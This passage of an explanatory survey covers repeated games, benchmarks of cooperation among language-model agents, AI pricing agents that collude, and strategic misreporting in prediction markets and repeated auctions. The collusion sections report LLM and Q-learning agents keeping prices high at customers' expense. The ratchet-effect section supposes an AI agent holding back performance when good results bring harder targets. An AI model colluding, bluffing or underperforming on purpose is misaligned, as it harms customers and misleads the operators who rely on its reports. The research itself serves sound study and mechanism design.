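where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

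3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so the condition holds when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 12.

For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Many experiments use T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which also gives a threshold of 1/2.

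The threat is credible because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting, so its best reply is to defect too. The policies are therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, and by the one-shot deviation principle, a player can't do better by changing several actions instead of one.

Tit-for-tat, a milder policy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players are also in a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2, but above 1/2 their threat to retaliate is not credible. Suppose Column defects once by mistake. If Row retaliates, Column copies that defection a round later, and the two take turns defecting. Row gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 3/(1 − δ²), or 15.8 at δ = 0.9. If Row cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating and Row's payoffs are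 worth 20. Row therefore does better by forgiving the mistake, but always forgiving would not deter Column from defecting.

### When the players know the last round

Now suppose that the game lasts exactly ten rounds and both players know it. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Both expect this whatever they do in round nine, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player gets 10 in total instead of the 20 they would get if both always cooperated. The same happens in a longer game, and in a game of uncertain length if both players know the latest round in which it could end.

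This argument holds only if the one-round game has a single equilibrium. If it has a good one and a bad one, the players can agree to finish with the good one if everyone has cooperated until then, and with the bad one otherwise. A small doubt about the other player's type can also delay the unravelling, as it did for the chain store.

A game that continues with a fixed probability after each round has no known last round from which to start the argument. A 50% chance of another round (δ = 0.5) is enough for cooperation with the payoffs above, even though the game then lasts only two rounds on average.

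### What the folk theorem allows

James Friedman proved in 1971 that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger version of what game theorists call the folk theorem. It uses two definitions:

- A combination of payoffs is **feasible** if the players can reach it on average by mixing outcomes of the one-round game.
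- A player's **minmax payoff** is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it replies as well as it can.

Any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player strictly more than its minmax payoff can be achieved in a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The players must also see what the others did. With three or more players, their interests must differ enough for the group to punish one player and still reward those who carry out the punishment.

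The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives little reason to expect it. Because the minmax payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is only 1, very unequal outcomes can also be equilibria. Suppose Row defects in every third round, Column always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Row averages 2.33 per round and Column 1.33. This is an equilibrium at δ = 0.9, because if Column defected when Row does, it would get only 1 per round from then on. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other, which the theorem does not cover.

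### Mistakes and hidden actions

Under imperfect monitoring, players see only an unreliable sign of what the others did. For example, a firm may notice that its sales have fallen without knowing whether a rival cut its price or demand dropped. A player using a grim trigger will therefore eventually punish someone who did nothing wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a study of how a reasoning model plays, notes that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

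Shorter punishments limit the damage from false alarms. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that players always notice a real defection, and that a false alarm follows 5% of the rounds in which both cooperate. A grim trigger ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average, and the average discounted payoff per round falls from 2 to 1.69. If the players instead defect for two rounds after an alarm and then resume cooperating, they average 1.92. Two rounds are still enough to deter defection, since cooperating is worth 19.2 in total and defecting once is worth 18.7, but one round would be slightly too short. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter used this idea to explain how price wars can break out among firms that never cheat on each other.

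### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well repetition works for language models and compared it with three other mechanisms. Their benchmark, CoopEval, covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they count as two models. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are those above.
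- **Public goods:** Three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **Trust:** An investor decides whether to invest with a partner, who decides whether to share the return. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
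- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Undercutting by 1 always pays, so rational players end up at 2.

The mechanisms change these games as follows:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
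- **Reputation:** Players get new partners each round and see what their partner did recently. An extended version adds what the partner's earlier partners had done.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator act for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate if both delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If each defector in the prisoner's dilemma owes the other player 2 points, cooperating becomes the dominant action.

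For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the extended reputation system can all support cooperation. If every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, the players can get the preferred payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Under repetition and the extended reputation system, this also requires that another round be likely enough. The proof uses variants of the grim trigger. As with the folk theorem, unconditional defection remains an equilibrium.

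In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | not tested |
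| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The difference between repetition and mediation is within the reported margins of error, but reputation clearly did worse than contracts. Repetition did less well partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. With reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought little reward.

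The last column simulates users switching to whichever models earn more. The models start with equal shares, and a model's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Without a mechanism, this switching drives out the more cooperative GPT-4o and lowers everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it leads to almost full cooperation. This is especially encouraging for repetition, which needs neither a mediator nor anyone to enforce payments. But the simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models, so it does not test what would happen if developers trained models to exploit the mechanism.

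### Whether models reason about the future

A model that cooperates because of future rounds should respond to how likely those rounds are. In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation hardly changed when the chance of another round varied from 0.7 to 0.9. This is weaker evidence against strategic reasoning than it seems, because all these values are above 1/2, the threshold above which cooperation can be an equilibrium. Values below 1/2 would be a better test.

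Other studies have found similar results, however. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which models cooperated often but largely ignored the chance of another round, which strongly affects how much people cooperate. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do. When conditions discouraged cooperation, most people defected completely, but the models still tended to trust the other player at first.

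A known last round provides another test. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. The models fell into three broad patterns:

- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so in 57% of final rounds.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten.
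- GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

People cooperate in about 10–20% of final rounds. None of the three patterns proves that a model worked backwards from the end. Gemini's last-round defection shows that it took the end into account, but with full backward induction it would have defected from the start.

The frontier models in this study played against fixed programs, and Gemini's behaviour can still be the best reply to them. Against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, while always cooperating earns 30 and always defecting earns 14. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that Claude may just not apply backward induction. The frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

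Affonso also measured how models respond to the other player's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% after it defected, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% and 0.3% of the time. Affonso likens Claude to tit-for-tat and Gemini to a grim trigger, but both policies defect immediately after a defection, so we can't tell from these figures which one a model follows. That would require observing what the models do after the other player defects and then returns to cooperating. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), which neither policy explains.

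### Signs of recall

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that models recognise the type of game and retrieve a matching level of cooperation. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game with four players, who each had 20 tokens per round. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory would suggest. But when the prompt said it was the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Smaller models contributed about the same whether or not the game had a fixed end. People's contributions in the same game fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' mostly stayed level or rose. Teo notes that larger models may be capable of backward induction, which would fit Affonso's results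 for Gemini.

Changing the payoffs gives clearer evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, created a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is the dominant action in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting could not raise its payoff, so the model was probably reproducing the last-round defection familiar from the usual game.

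The study covers 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the ordinary version, none cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20–50%. Irrelevant details also affected cooperation. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order.

The models also used punishment differently from people. In one public goods game, players could pay 1 point to take 3 points from someone else after seeing the contributions. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls, and the two that never punished showed no change. The option to punish therefore doesn't sustain cooperation unless the targets respond by contributing more.

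### A benchmark that corrected itself

Researchers can compare a model with the theory only if the model has the information the theory assumes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, withdrew one of their conclusions for this reason. The first release of their benchmark described a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random length and a known upper limit, and compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. But every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompts gave only the number of the current round. For players who don't know when a game will end, conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium, so the models' cooperation was not a departure from rational play.

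Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that their software had recorded empty answers as defections. Some models had used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning before answering. This affected 78% of Kimi K2's moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76% late in the game, which looked like the unravelling that theory predicts. Among valid answers, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round.

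### When a longer memory reduces cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that remembering more rounds often makes cooperation harder for language models to sustain. In theory it should not, since players can ignore the older rounds. They had copies of the same model play up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Seven models each played the four types of game used in CoopEval.

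Models mostly defected when they could see no earlier rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was highest when they could see a few rounds and fell as the history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a long history keeps old conflicts in the prompt. One stray defection leads to retaliation, and the record of both makes further defection more likely. Two of their experiments support this. When they replaced the real history with invented cooperation but kept the prompt the same length, the models cooperated much more, so the content of the history matters as well as its length. When the models decided without written reasoning, longer histories often reduced cooperation less, so reasoning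 about the history can make the problem worse.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the fine-tuned model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. A simple intervention can therefore counter the decline in cooperation, but better foresight may not be the cause. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not their outcome, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate.

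Forgetting helps here because agents stop retaliating for old wrongs, whereas it helped the investment bot in Berker and colleagues' example by removing an opportunity to cheat. A developer could therefore improve cooperation by showing agents less history, but agents that saw no history could not respond to each other's behaviour.

### Gossip among strangers

Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice, but they can still cooperate if their future partners learn what they did. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The players then switch roles and get new partners, and no pair meets again.

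Suppose everyone can see all past actions and helps only those who have never refused to help. Donating costs c now and brings b in the next round, so it pays if δb ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/b

If only the two players involved know what happened, nobody else can punish a refusal to donate, and Zhu and colleagues prove that everyone defects. Gossip can replace direct observation if recipients report truthfully and donors act on the reports. But if everyone ignores the gossip, universal defection is again an equilibrium.

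The experiments compared four chat models with four reasoning models. In some games, recipients could gossip by posting public comments about donors. With no gossip and no fixed end, the reasoning models never donated, while the chat model GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time. With gossip, o4-mini donated 98% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode 100%, and the other two reasoning models about 70%. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, although some chat models still donated.

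Donations also generally rose with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models. Together, these results are the best evidence here that some models respond to future payoffs and do not just recall that cooperation is good. They also suggest that reasoning makes a model's cooperation depend more on whether cooperating raises its payoff, rather than making the model less cooperative in general.

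These agents did much better than those in CoopEval's reputation games. One reason may be that the gossip contained judgements as well as facts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 0 or 1, without explaining what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply. Gossip was also fairly robust to abuse. Agents gradually stopped helping a player who always defected, and most models earned more than a pair of attackers who praised each other and slandered everyone else.

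### Cooperation at other people's expense

The same reasoning that supports cooperation can support collusion. Firms that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Suppose n firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. At the monopoly price, the firms together earn 1 per round and share it equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly earns almost 1 for a single round, after which a permanent price war reduces all profits to 0. Keeping the price high pays if

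(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. This fits laboratory evidence, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If the others take k rounds to notice the lower price, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With two firms and a three-round delay, δ must be at least 0.79. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly predicts that collusion between AI pricing agents needs more patience if one agent has poorer market data, because that agent cannot reliably detect price cuts and so cannot credibly threaten to punish them. In the paper's model, collusion is also harder when agents differ in patience, since the less patient one is more tempted to undercut.

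In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to set prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of real petrol stations in Germany. The study found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the programs' responses to each other mattered, although the stations chose for themselves whether to adopt the software.

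Language models can reach similar results without any training on the market. Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves, each specialising in certain products. The firms remembered past rounds but could not communicate directly.

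### Whether high prices need punishment

Researchers disagree about what keeps these prices high. One view is that the agents have learned a version of the grim trigger, in which nobody undercuts for fear of a price war. The agents' response to forced price cuts in Calvano and colleagues' experiment supports this view. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that researchers look for the same pattern in language models by checking whether the models' reasoning mentions price wars and how the models respond to rivals' past prices. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars contributed to high prices.

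On another view, the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting would be more profitable. A basic Q-learner updates its estimate only for the action it took, so it may rarely find out what a lower price would have earned. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2024 finding that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the payoffs of actions it did not take. Krueger and colleagues' results also support this view, because some of their Q-learners kept cooperating with a discount factor of 0, which gives future punishment no weight.

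High prices can also arise without threats or mistakes of this kind. In 2024, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved this for two sellers, one of which sets prices with a no-regret learner. The other seller looks for a profitable way to price against the learner, and may use a fixed mix of prices that never responds to it. If the mix often includes high prices, the learner does best by slightly undercutting them, so its own prices are high too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites evidence that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, everyone's prices rise.

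These explanations predict different results when an experimenter forces one agent to cut its price. If punishment sustains the high price, the rival should retaliate and make the cut unprofitable. If the agents have failed to learn, the cut should be profitable. An experimenter could also hide rivals' past prices from the agents, which should lower prices that depend on punishment because the agents can no longer see whom to punish.

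A ban on retaliatory pricing would help only if retaliation is what keeps prices high, whereas penalties based on the harm to customers apply whatever the cause. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that a fixed fine stays the same however large or long-lasting the overcharge, while damages grow with it. A patient agent could treat a fixed fine as a one-time cost of collusion, but damages reduce its profit in every round it keeps prices high.

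## Truthful reporting when the agent will report again

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly also act on each other's reports, such as forecasts, bids, or yes-or-no answers to offers. A rule is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice. Several well-known rules are incentive compatible for an agent that reports once. An agent that will report again may do better overall by misreporting the first time, accepting a slightly worse result on that report to mislead whoever acts before its second report.

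### Paying for one honest forecast

A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probability it reported and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. In its simplest form, it is −(x − r)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

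Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p. Its expected score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting r = p. If it believes the probability is 0.7, it expects −0.21 from reporting 0.7 and −0.30 from reporting 1. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. It has no lower limit, so a forecaster that is certain of something false gets minus infinity. Both results assume that the forecaster cares only about its expected score and that its report does not affect the event.

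Developers can use such scores to train language models. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues gave models 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then subtracted the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. A model does best under this rule by stating its confidence honestly. If its answer is correct with probability p, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

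### A market that pays for improvements

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule extends this idea to several forecasters. The market has one public forecast, which any trader may replace. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. With the quadratic score, a trader who believes p and moves the forecast from q to r expects

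(p − q)² − (p − r)²

A trader cannot affect the score of the forecast it replaces, so if it trades only once, it does best to report p, which earns it (p − q)². The market's sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the first, because the payments in between cancel out. If the market opens at 0.52, the sponsor never pays more than 0.52², or about 0.27, however many traders take part.

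A company might use such a market to ask its employees whether a product will launch on time. But employees can usually trade more than once, so they might bluff, which means betting against their own information to deceive other traders and profit from the others' mistakes. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) studied when traders will do this.

### A lie that pays

Suppose Alice sees a bit a and Bob sees a bit b. The bits are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.6. The market forecasts whether the bits are equal, and the opening forecast is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

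Alice assigns probability 0.6 to the bits being equal if a = 1, and 0.4 if a = 0. Bob trusts her, so he works out a from her report and combines it with his own bit. The table shows what Alice can expect when a = 1.

| Alice's first report | Expected gain from it | Bob's report | Gain from her second report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.0064 | correct: 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.52 (no change) | 0 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
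| 0.4 (a lie) | −0.0336 | wrong: 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.9664 |

After the lie, Bob believes that a = 0. If his own bit is 1, he concludes that the bits differ and reports 0. Alice then infers that b = 1 and moves the forecast to 1, which earns her a full point. If Bob's bit is 0, he reports 1 and she corrects the forecast to 0.

Alice's gain from lying comes from Bob, who expects 0.24 if she is honest and −0.72 if she lies. Together they expect 0.2464 either way. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, proves this in general. The last forecast combines what both traders know, whatever Alice reports first, so their total reward is fixed and her best first report is the one that minimises Bob's expected reward. In the example, the sponsor pays the same amount and gets the correct final forecast in both cases. The lie harms Bob and anyone who relies on the forecast before Alice corrects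 it.

### When Bob is wary

If Bob expected Alice to always lie, he would read 0.4 as a sign that a = 1, and she would then gain by telling the truth. A bluff can therefore be part of an equilibrium only if Alice is unpredictable. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice and Bob each toss a coin, and a market with the logarithmic score forecasts whether both show heads. Alice can either report honestly or pretend to have heads. If the coins are fair, she pretends a third of the time when she has tails. So when Bob has heads and her report suggests heads too, he puts the probability of two heads at 75% instead of 100%.

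Alice can also simply keep quiet. In the example with the bits, let α be Bob's probability that a = 1 after he has seen her report. His expected reward is then

0.96(α − 0.5)²

If Alice reveals nothing, α stays at 0.6 and Bob expects 0.0096. If she reveals her bit, α becomes 1 or 0 and he expects 0.24. Bob's expected reward curves upwards as a function of α, so anything Alice reveals raises it on average. Her best plan against a Bob who understands her strategy is to leave the forecast at 0.52 and make her real trade last. She then expects 0.16 when a = 1, which is much less than she could get by deceiving a trusting Bob but 25 times as much as she would get by reporting honestly.

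Unlike Row in Conitzer's game, Alice does not need a commitment in this kind of market. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that if Alice could commit to a rule for what her first report reveals, her best rule would also be part of an equilibrium without commitment, apart from a negligible error. Commitment may make the game easier to analyse, but it would not give her a better outcome than the best equilibrium does.

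### When honesty survives

Chen and colleagues reduce the problem to whether Alice would rather trade first or second if she and Bob could each trade only once. If she would rather go first, she reports honestly at once even when she can trade again. For the logarithmic score, they answer this question for two ways traders' information can be related.

Suppose a market forecasts whether a batch of products contains good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor, and each trader has bought one. To someone who already knew the quality, one buyer's experience would reveal nothing about another's. In such cases, Bob's expected profit is

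H(b | Alice's report) − H(b | event)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about Bob's information. The more Alice reveals, the easier it is to predict what Bob knows, and the less he can earn by adding it. She therefore minimises his profit by revealing everything, and honest reporting at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium.

Now suppose the market forecasts an election and each trader knows how they will vote. The votes are independent, but together they determine the result. Here Alice would rather go second, and honesty is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. If the market has no fixed last round, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) uses graphs to explain the difference. In a causal diagram, the quality of the materials is a fork with arrows to both traders' observations, while the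 election result is a collider with arrows from both votes. The two-bit example also has a collider.

Many cases are neither, and *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a more general condition that depends on whether pieces of information are substitutes or complements. For someone who wants to know whether it will rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once you have the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together. Traders reveal their information immediately in every equilibrium if it consists of substitutes in a strong enough sense, and delay as long as possible if it consists of strong complements. Chen and Waggoner also found that a designer cannot always choose a forecasting problem that turns given pieces of information into substitutes.

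The choice of score also matters, although the quadratic and logarithmic scores are equally good for a single report. Ban considers forecasts of a quantity, such as a company's earnings, where the traders' estimates have normally distributed errors. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally accurate and have no other information in common. Under the logarithmic score, Alice is honest as long as the correlation between their errors is at least −1/2. Under the quadratic score, honesty is never her best reply when she can report again. In some cases small lies do not benefit her, but a large enough lie does.

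Even honest traders may fail to combine what they know. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes a market on whether a candidate will become president. One trader knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus. The other knows only whether the Iowa result will match the national one. Each puts the candidate's chances at 50% whichever way their information turns out, so their honest forecasts reveal nothing. Adding a market on the Iowa result solves the problem, because the first trader's forecast in that market reveals what they know. The bits would cause the same problem if each equalled 1 with probability 0.5.

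### Three repairs and their costs

Ban proposes three changes to the market and compares them with the ordinary rule. "Prompt" means that traders strictly prefer to report as soon as they can.

| Rule | Honest | Reveals everything | Prompt | Limits the sponsor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market scoring rule | no | yes | no | yes |
| Everyone gets the final forecast's score | yes | yes | no | no |
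| Each trader gets only its lowest payment | yes | no | no | yes |
| Later forecasts count for less | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If everyone receives the score of the final forecast, Alice has no reason to mislead Bob, since his mistakes would lower her reward too. But someone who knows nothing can join and collect the same reward. If each trader instead receives only the lowest payment that any of its forecasts earned, a second forecast can't increase its pay. Each trader then reports once, honestly, but has to guess the best time to do so and never shares what it learns afterwards. The sponsor must also check identities, because Alice could otherwise return under another name.

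Ban prefers the last option, which multiplies each score by a weight k that falls over time. A trader who replaces a forecast made at time t′ with a new one at time t receives

k(t)S(new) − k(t′)S(old)

In the example with the bits, lying makes Alice's first forecast worse by 0.04 on average and Bob's forecast worse by 1. Her loss is multiplied by the weight on her first forecast, and her gain from Bob's error is multiplied by the weight on his. Honesty is therefore best if her first forecast counts at least 25 times as much as his. At that ratio, she also gains nothing by leaving the forecast unchanged.

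With such a steep discount, the sponsor would pay Bob almost entirely for information it already has. If the weights are 1 and 0.04, he can expect 0.2304 for repeating Alice's forecast of 0.6, and 0.24 for adding what he knows. Ban acknowledges this flaw but considers its effect minor, which is more plausible when a mild discount is enough. Deducting the unearned part of the payment would restore the incentive to lie.

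Under the logarithmic score, no finite discount would work for the bits, because Alice's lie makes Bob certain of something false and his score is minus infinity. Ban's general results likewise exclude cases where one trader's information and the outcome together exactly determine the other trader's information. For normally distributed errors, some discount works under either score unless the errors are perfectly correlated.

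A sponsor also has to choose the discount without knowing exactly how the traders' information is related. Ban suggests basing the discount on the number of forecasts instead of the number of days, so it is steepest when many traders revise at once. After a company issues a profit warning, for example, all analysts have similar new information, and the first to report could mislead the others. The sponsor could reset the weights at random, unannounced times to keep them from becoming too small.

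Chen and colleagues had proposed a simpler discount that multiplies a trader's whole payment by a factor that shrinks with each round. This discount does not rule out bluffing, but they prove that when traders' information is independent, the forecast approaches the correct one exponentially fast in every equilibrium.

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, set a higher standard by requiring honesty to be best for a trader even if others are manipulating the market. They show that ordinary markets meet this standard only if traders report in a fixed order, each trader reports once and influences others only through that report, and no trader expects to lose by taking others' views into account. They also design markets that need none of these conditions but expose the sponsor to a larger worst-case loss, which they prove is the smallest possible for such markets.

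### Prices that depend on past purchases

A buyer's decision to accept a price is also a report, because it reveals something about what the product is worth to the buyer. In a single round, a buyer does best to accept any price below that value. For example, if the product is worth 10 to the buyer and the price is 8, buying it gains the buyer 2.

Now suppose the seller will set another price in a second round. If the buyer accepts 8, the seller concludes that the product is worth more and charges 10 next time. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges 6. With a discount factor of δ, the buyer compares

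- accepting: 2 + 0δ = 2
- refusing: 0 + 4δ

Refusing is better if δ is more than 1/2. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The term comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target got a higher one the next year, so managers had a reason to hold back. An AI agent could face a similar incentive if its operators respond to good performance with harder targets.

The ratchet effect occurs because the seller cannot commit to future prices. If the seller could commit to a price of 8 in both rounds, the buyer would accept both times and the seller would earn 16. Without commitment, a seller facing a patient buyer sells only in the second round and earns 6. The buyer would not believe a promise to keep the price at 8, because the seller would gain by raising it after the first sale. A seller who understood the buyer's incentives would infer less from a refusal, as a wary Bob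 does from Alice's report, but a first purchase would still be evidence that the buyer can pay more.

### Sellers that learn

A seller who commits to a fixed price still has to choose it. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) ask whether a seller can learn the right price from a buyer who knows how the seller learns. Their work was motivated by online advertising, where many auctions have only one bidder and the seller's minimum price alone determines what that bidder pays.

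A standard no-regret learner does badly here. If a buyer refuses every price above a few cents, the learner ends up charging a few cents because higher prices earn nothing. This is the reverse of Hartline's example, in which the seller exploits a learning buyer. The learner has no regret in the usual sense, because a few cents was the best fixed price given the buyer's refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

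The result depends on the buyer's patience. Let T be the number of rounds and T_γ the sum of the buyer's discount factors over those rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, T_γ is at most 100. If the product is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, then for every learning rule there is some buyer who causes a strategic regret of at least

T_γ/12

Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 8 for a buyer with a discount factor of 0.99 and 833 for one who does not discount. Against a buyer who does not discount, the seller's loss per round does not approach zero, however long the seller learns.

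The proof reduces the repeated game to a single decision. Under any learning rule, each possible value leads the buyer to some sequence of prices and purchases. A buyer could always imitate one with a different value, so its own sequence must be at least as good for it. Averaging each sequence gives a one-round rule under which a buyer does best by reporting its true value. No such rule can charge every buyer nearly what the product is worth to them, so no learning rule can do so in the repeated game. This limit holds even when the seller can commit, since Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its learning rule in advance and follows it.

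A seller can learn from a less patient buyer. One pricing rule starts with the highest possible price, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. Buying therefore doesn't raise later prices, but a buyer may still refuse in order to lower them. Suppose the price in the earlier example stays at 8 after a purchase and falls to 6 after a refusal. With two rounds, the buyer does better to accept the first offer if the discount factor δ is below 1. With three rounds, the buyer does better to refuse once and then buy twice at 6 if δ is more than about 0.62. The seller therefore lowers the price in small steps, so that the buyer gains little by waiting.

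Another rule alternates between testing prices and using the price that did best in the tests. A buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is using the chosen price, because those choices don't affect anything later. Lying during the tests can lower the later price, but the buyer has to give up good purchases to do it, and longer tests mean giving up more. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a version with random test prices. In that version, a buyer loses little by lying only when the test price is close to the buyer's value, and those lies distort the seller's estimate least.

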